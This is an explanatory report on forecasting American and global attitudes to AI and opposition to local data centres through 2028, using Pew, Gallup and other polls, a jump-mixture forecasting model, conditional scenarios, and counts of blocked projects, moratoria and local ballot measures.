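Pew also asks its concerned-or-excited question in its international surveys. In spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and of the 25 countries surveyed only Italy matched them, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The share was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, and Pew Research Center put the median country at 34%.

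The next survey, in 2026, covered 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes a mix of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. To measure change from the old median of 34%, a forecaster has to compare only the countries that Pew surveyed both times, because adding a dozen countries can change a median even if nobody has changed their mind.

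Gallup's survey of 37 countries, published five days later, gave a much more positive impression. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The results need not conflict, because the two organisations asked different questions. People in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

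The clearest worldwide trend comes from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly report that draws on international polls by Ipsos. The share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Stanford report highlights growing disconnect between AI insiders and everyone else* (2026). Over the same period, concern among Americans under 30 rose by 8 points in Pew's surveys. A forecast for young Americans based on the worldwide trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

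## What should a forecast of AI acceptance or backlash look like?

The record of past forecasts supports starting from the latest poll result, adding a small trend only if there is a reason for one, and setting the width of the range from the size of past errors. But the forecaster first has to choose a question that a later poll or vote could settle, unlike "Will there be a backlash against AI?"

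Even on a narrow subject, a forecast's accuracy can depend on which survey it is checked against. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre (a building full of computers that run AI) in their own area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* puts the figure at 49% in a survey that ended the same month. A forecast of 60% would have been 11 points too low for Gallup and 11 points too high for Annenberg.

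The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the question or event, who will measure it and when, and decide in advance what to do if the wording or survey method changes.
2. Use the latest reading as the central forecast.
3. Add a damped trend only for a stated reason, such as the same movement in a second pollster's series.
4. Take the width of the range from past misses over the same number of years. If the series is short, borrow misses from other technologies.
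5. Work out how the forecast would change if particular events happened.
6. When the result arrives, compare the miss with that of a no-change forecast.

### Pew's question in mid-2028

Pew's question on whether AI makes people more concerned or more excited is a good target for a forecast, because its wording has stayed the same since 2022 and Pew has asked it every summer since 2023. In the latest survey, 52% were more concerned. If Pew keeps to this schedule, the mid-2028 survey will be the second after that one.

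Some evidence supports adding a trend. Several other American polls on AI became more negative in 2026, and concern among people under 30 is still rising in Pew's surveys. Nationally, Pew's figure rose by half a point a year between 2024 and 2026. A damped trend with φ = 0.8 adds 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 0.7 points by 2028, which gives a centre of 53%. The average rise since 2021, 3 points per survey, would give 56%. But nearly all of that rise came in one jump in 2023, so the forecast should account for jumps in its range rather than in its trend.

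Between each survey and the one two later, the figure has so far changed by +15, +13, −2 and +1 points. The +15 and +13 both include the 2023 jump, so the four changes are not independent. The +15 also starts from the 2021 survey, in which Pew Research Center asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after explaining that they learn human tasks such as recognising speech.

The typical size of the four changes (their root mean square) is 10 points. A bell curve with that standard deviation, centred on 53%, has an 80% range of 40% to 66%. But opinion has either hardly moved or moved a lot, whereas a bell curve makes medium-sized changes common. Forecasting small and large changes separately fits the record better.

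| Case | Chance | Centre (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 75% | 53 | 3 |
| Jump up | 15% | 65 | 4 |
| Jump down | 10% | 41 | 4 |

The 12-point jump size is the average of three sudden rises in yearly technology polls: 14 points in Pew's AI series in 2023, and 10 and 13 points in AAA's surveys on fear of self-driving cars. Fear in AAA's surveys also once fell 15 points within a year, so the forecast has to allow for downward jumps too.

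The 25% chance of a jump is a judgement. One of the five intervals between Pew's surveys contained a jump, and at that rate the chance of at least one in the next two is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. But Gallup's question on nuclear energy never moved by 10 points within two years in seventeen readings, which suggests a lower chance. Upward jumps get more of the 25% than downward ones because other AI polls have been moving up, and because 37% of Americans are still equally concerned and excited, so many people could become more concerned than excited.

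Together the three cases give an 80% range of 46% to 63% and a 95% range of 38% to 69%. The combined forecast has a 9% chance of a reading below 45%, a 77% chance of one between 45% and 60%, and a 14% chance of one above 60%. Without jumps, the 80% range would be 49% to 57%. The assumed probability of a jump matters much more than moving the centre by a point or two.

### What particular events would do

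A company or government planning for 2028 may care less about the range of a forecast than about what would follow from one event. Forecasters can estimate this with a conditional forecast, as long as they define the event as precisely as the outcome they are predicting.

**A large AI accident.** The condition could be that official investigators blame an AI system for several deaths in the United States in the year before Pew's survey. Fear of self-driving cars was 10 points higher after the fatal Uber crash of 2018, but evidence is mixed on whether Chernobyl and Fukushima changed American opinion of nuclear power. A rise of about 8 points, to 61%, is a reasonable central estimate. It should be lower if the accident happens in 2027, because news coverage will have had time to fade.

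**Visible job losses.** SmarterX, an AI education company, cites an Axios–Generation Lab poll in which 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. A forecast could be conditional on this share passing 50%. Between 2024 and 2026, concern about AI among under-30s rose 16 points, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose 12 points. If job losses spread to older workers and national concern rose half as much as it did among under-30s, it would reach about 60%. This is the least certain of the estimates, because nobody has shown that fear for jobs caused the rise among the young.

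The likely presidential nominee of one party could campaign for national limits on AI in the spring of 2028. For comparison, Republican support for wind and solar power fell by 11 to 13 points in the first year after the presidency changed parties. If Democratic concern about AI rose by 12 points, from 56% to 68%, and Republican concern stayed at 49%, national concern would be about 58%. If Republican concern also fell by 12 points, to 37%, national concern would stay near 52% while the party gap grew from 7 points to 31. A forecaster who watched only the national figure could miss that split.

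Conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the overall forecast. The 2028 forecast has an average of about 54%, slightly above its centre because jumps up are more likely than jumps down. If an accident has a 20% chance and would raise the average to 61%, the average without an accident must be about 52%, since 0.2 × 61 + 0.8 × 52 ≈ 54. Forecasters who predict a large shift after every bad event but still call no change the most likely result have usually not checked this.

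### Opposition to data centres

The backlash against AI has so far gone furthest over data centres. *Opposition to data centers growing*, from Emerson College Polling, repeats a question from December 2025. The other repeated questions come from Annenberg, Kennedy (2026) in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, and the research service Heatmap Pro, whose results TechRadar reports in *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

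| Share of Americans (%) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose one in or near their community (Emerson) | 42 (December 2025) | 63 (2026) |
| Oppose new ones in their area (Annenberg) | 49 (March 2026) | 61 (four months later) |
| Mostly bad for the environment (Kennedy) | 39 (January 2026) | 54 (August 2026) |
| Mostly bad for home energy costs (Kennedy) | 38 (January 2026) | 50 (August 2026) |
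| Mostly bad for quality of life nearby (Kennedy) | 30 (January 2026) | 49 (August 2026) |
| Would strongly support one in their area (Heatmap Pro) | 13 (2025) | 4 (August 2026) |

Opinion of technology rarely moves as fast as Annenberg's figure has risen. If the rise continued in a straight line, the figure would pass 100% in just over a year. Even a damped trend with φ = 0.8 per four-month step would level off at 109%, so damping has to be much stronger after a jump. With φ = 0.5, the figure levels off at 73%.

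In Emerson's polls, most of the new opponents had been neutral. The neutral share fell from 25% to 10%, while support fell by only 6 points. Many of the earlier answers probably reflected weakly held opinions. In February 2026, E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reported that a majority still backed building data centers in the United States, though many respondents said they knew little about them.

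A forecaster who relied on general attitudes to AI would have missed the rise in opposition to local data centres. That opposition rose 12 points in four months, while Annenberg found that the share of people who expect AI to affect the country negatively stayed at 39%. Pew's measure of concern about AI rose only 2 points in the year to June 2026.

One reason is that most opponents of data centres object to the buildings themselves. In a Gallup survey in April, half of them mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned local quality of life. Most of the other objections were to AI itself. In its focus on local and resource effects, the dispute resembles those over wind farms and reactors, although Gallup found less opposition to a nuclear plant (53%) than to a data centre (71%) in similarly worded questions.

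If the objections are mainly practical, developers may be able to answer some of them. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, found in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* that voters supported data centres running on clean energy by 25 points. ARI, which lobbies for AI regulation, found in its *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026) that 24% would stop a project outright, while 58% chose another option. Both groups chose questions that suit their own proposals, and people usually respond more warmly to a description of an ideal project than to a real one.

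### Blocked projects and who counts them

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch sells its full reports, and its newsletter covers the political risks of data centre projects, so it has a commercial reason to make those risks look large.

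Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. It called this a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike. In the next quarter, Data Center Watch's count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion. That is still more than half of the large developments it began tracking in those months, but a forecast that extended the rise would have been wrong about the direction within one quarter.

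Relae, a company that sells climate services, counts only data centre projects that community opposition stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). The article gives the total value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion, since a single large data centre can cost $2 billion.

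Dollar totals are the least reliable part of these counts. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that $64 billion of investment was halted in the third quarter alone. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), gives the same figure as an estimate of projects blocked or delayed as of August. A forecaster should check the source of this figure before extrapolating from it. McGuireWoods also advises developers, who are more likely to need a lawyer if the opposition is serious.

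All these counts depend on someone deciding why a project stopped. A developer may blame the neighbours for stopping a project that lacked money or a grid connection. A delayed project may still go ahead, and the number of blocked projects can rise just because companies propose more projects.

### Moratoria and votes

Laws are easier to count. McGuireWoods reports that, as of August 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had proposed moratoria (temporary bans) on new data centres, and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. According to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*, she broadly agreed with the bill but wanted an exemption for a data centre planned on the site of a closed mill.

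New York's legislature passed a moratorium on data centre permits on 4 June. A North Dakota Legislature briefing describes it as a one-year halt to state permits for data centres with a peak draw above 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, making New York the first state with such a law. Texas, under a Republican governor, halted new grid connections for data centres until an audit is complete.

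Most state bills to restrict data centres have done less well than local rules. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that Virginia's moratorium bill died even though its sponsor belonged to the majority party. South Dakota rejected a statewide pause but passed a law protecting local governments' right to ban data centres. Some places act before anyone has proposed a specific project, such as an Arkansas county that adopted a moratorium until 2031 (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

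The clearest results came on 3 November 2026, when voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including 5 full bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where a poll in October found 71% in favour of a temporary ban.

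Voters chose limits on data centres in 40 of 41 measures, and in all six measures earlier in the year, so 46 of 47 is a good base rate for similar votes. It is not the rate at which American towns in general would vote against data centres, because measures reach the ballot mostly where there is already a fight, and nine of the 41 were non-binding. For the three local votes due in December, two in Arkansas and one in North Dakota, a forecaster could have started with about a 95% chance of the restrictive side winning each, or slightly less in North Dakota, the only state where that side had lost.

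These votes differ from the 2012 vote on GM labels in California, where a large early majority for labelling disappeared after a $45 million opposition campaign. Companies may yet spend that much on data centre measures. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers are fighting back and have already had some success.

It is less certain that data centres decided elections for public office. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an opinion article, cites Texas Democrats who campaigned on the subject and won. But Democrats gained 262 state legislative seats across the country that night, and many of these candidates would therefore have won anyway. Data Center Watch, which has an incentive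 to find an effect, wrote in September that there was limited evidence that positions on data centres consistently determine who wins.

### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Errors in past forecasts are a good guide to the uncertainty for 2028 only if opinion on AI behaves like opinion on the technologies those forecasts covered. AI differs from those technologies in some ways that increase the uncertainty and others that reduce it.

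AI products change within months, while Americans who answered Gallup's nuclear question in 2010 and 2025 were judging much the same reactors. A new product could cause another jump in opinion like the one after ChatGPT, in either direction, which widens the forecast's range. A medical breakthrough might reassure people as much as a frightening system would alarm them.

Many people already use AI, which should narrow the range of the forecast, because opinions based on direct experience tend to be more stable. By contrast, few people had any experience of a nuclear reactor or knew they were eating GM food. Wide use also makes a ban on chatbots unlikely, because so many voters would lose something they use. But young adults' opinions have not stayed steady despite their experience with AI, so the range should probably be only slightly narrower. For data centres, it shouldn't be narrower at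 all, because hardly anyone uses one directly.

Firms and governments also react to the polls. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes a pledge that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed in March 2026 to build their own energy infrastructure, so that households would not pay for it. If such promises work, they move opinion back towards its earlier level. This pledge did not do so quickly, since the share of Americans who think data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs was 12 points higher in August than in January. Reactions can also make a dispute worse. For example, President Trump's attacks on communities that block data centres may harden both sides' positions.

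There is more reason to widen the 2028 range than to narrow it. If the chance of a jump is 36%, as Pew's own series suggests, instead of 25%, the 80% range widens from 46–63% to 43–65%, all else equal.

### Three views of the next two years

**People will get used to AI.** The Rainey Center, an American policy organisation, holds a version of this view about data centres. It argues that accurate information and binding commitments can persuade voters, even though 48% of people in its own poll viewed data centres unfavourably and 29% favourably. The case is stronger for AI in general, because concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen since 2023 and most chatbot users say chatbots make them more productive.

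So far, people who have heard more about data centres have been more likely to oppose them. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* found that 67% of those who had heard a lot about them thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. This could be because opponents read more about the subject, but opposition also grew during 2026 as awareness spread.

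**Backlash will grow.** Data Center Watch states this view most plainly when it describes a "structural shift". The strongest evidence for it is how organised the opposition is. Data Center Watch counts 843 local groups in 49 states, and they can share methods, petition signatures and model laws. In Gallup's March survey, 48% of Americans strongly opposed a local data centre and only 7% strongly favoured one, so the people most likely to attend a hearing are mostly opponents. A movement like this can outlast the public mood that created it, as the German campaign against nuclear power did. The argument is weaker when extended from data centres to AI, because people can oppose a data centre over its water use and still use chatbots.

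**Opinion will split by party.** Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe attitudes as increasingly polarised, with opposition growing much faster among Democrats. In the same poll, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters (Washington Examiner, *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*). Earlier in the year, the POLITICO poll found that views of data centres shift noticeably when the question links them to Trump. Renewable energy is the precedent for this kind of split, and voters are already getting party cues on data centres, with Trump promoting them and Democrats campaigning against them.

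Republicans have not followed Trump on data centres so far. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of them opposed new data centres in their area, and Heatmap Pro found that Republican opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points. Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene, two Republicans who have fallen out with Trump, have also voiced scepticism. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports a September poll in which concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the year, and presents the parties as agreeing on the subject.

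None of these groups has published a number for 2028, so the thresholds in the table are rough translations of what each view implies.

| | People get used to AI | Backlash grows | Opinion splits by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, Pew, June 2028 (now 52%) | Below 45% | Above 60% | 45–60% |
| Democrats minus Republicans on that question (now 7 points) | Under 10 | Under 10 | Over 20 |
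| Oppose a local data centre, Annenberg (latest 61%) | Below 50% | Above 70% | 55–65%, with Republicans below 45% |
| Reading that would count against the view | Concern among under-30s above 55% | Data Center Watch's count falls for a year while companies propose as many projects | Republican opposition to local data centres still rising |

The 2028 forecast gives a 9% chance that concern will reach the level expected from familiarity and a 14% chance that it will reach the level expected from growing backlash. A party split is harder to judge because the parties could diverge while overall concern stays the same. Between 2023 and 2026, the party gap swung by 20 points towards greater Democratic concern. For 2028, a straight-line projection gives a gap of 20 points, a damped trend with φ = 0.8 gives about 17, and assuming no change leaves it at 7. A gap of more than 20 points would require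 the swing to continue without slowing, which trends in this record have seldom done.
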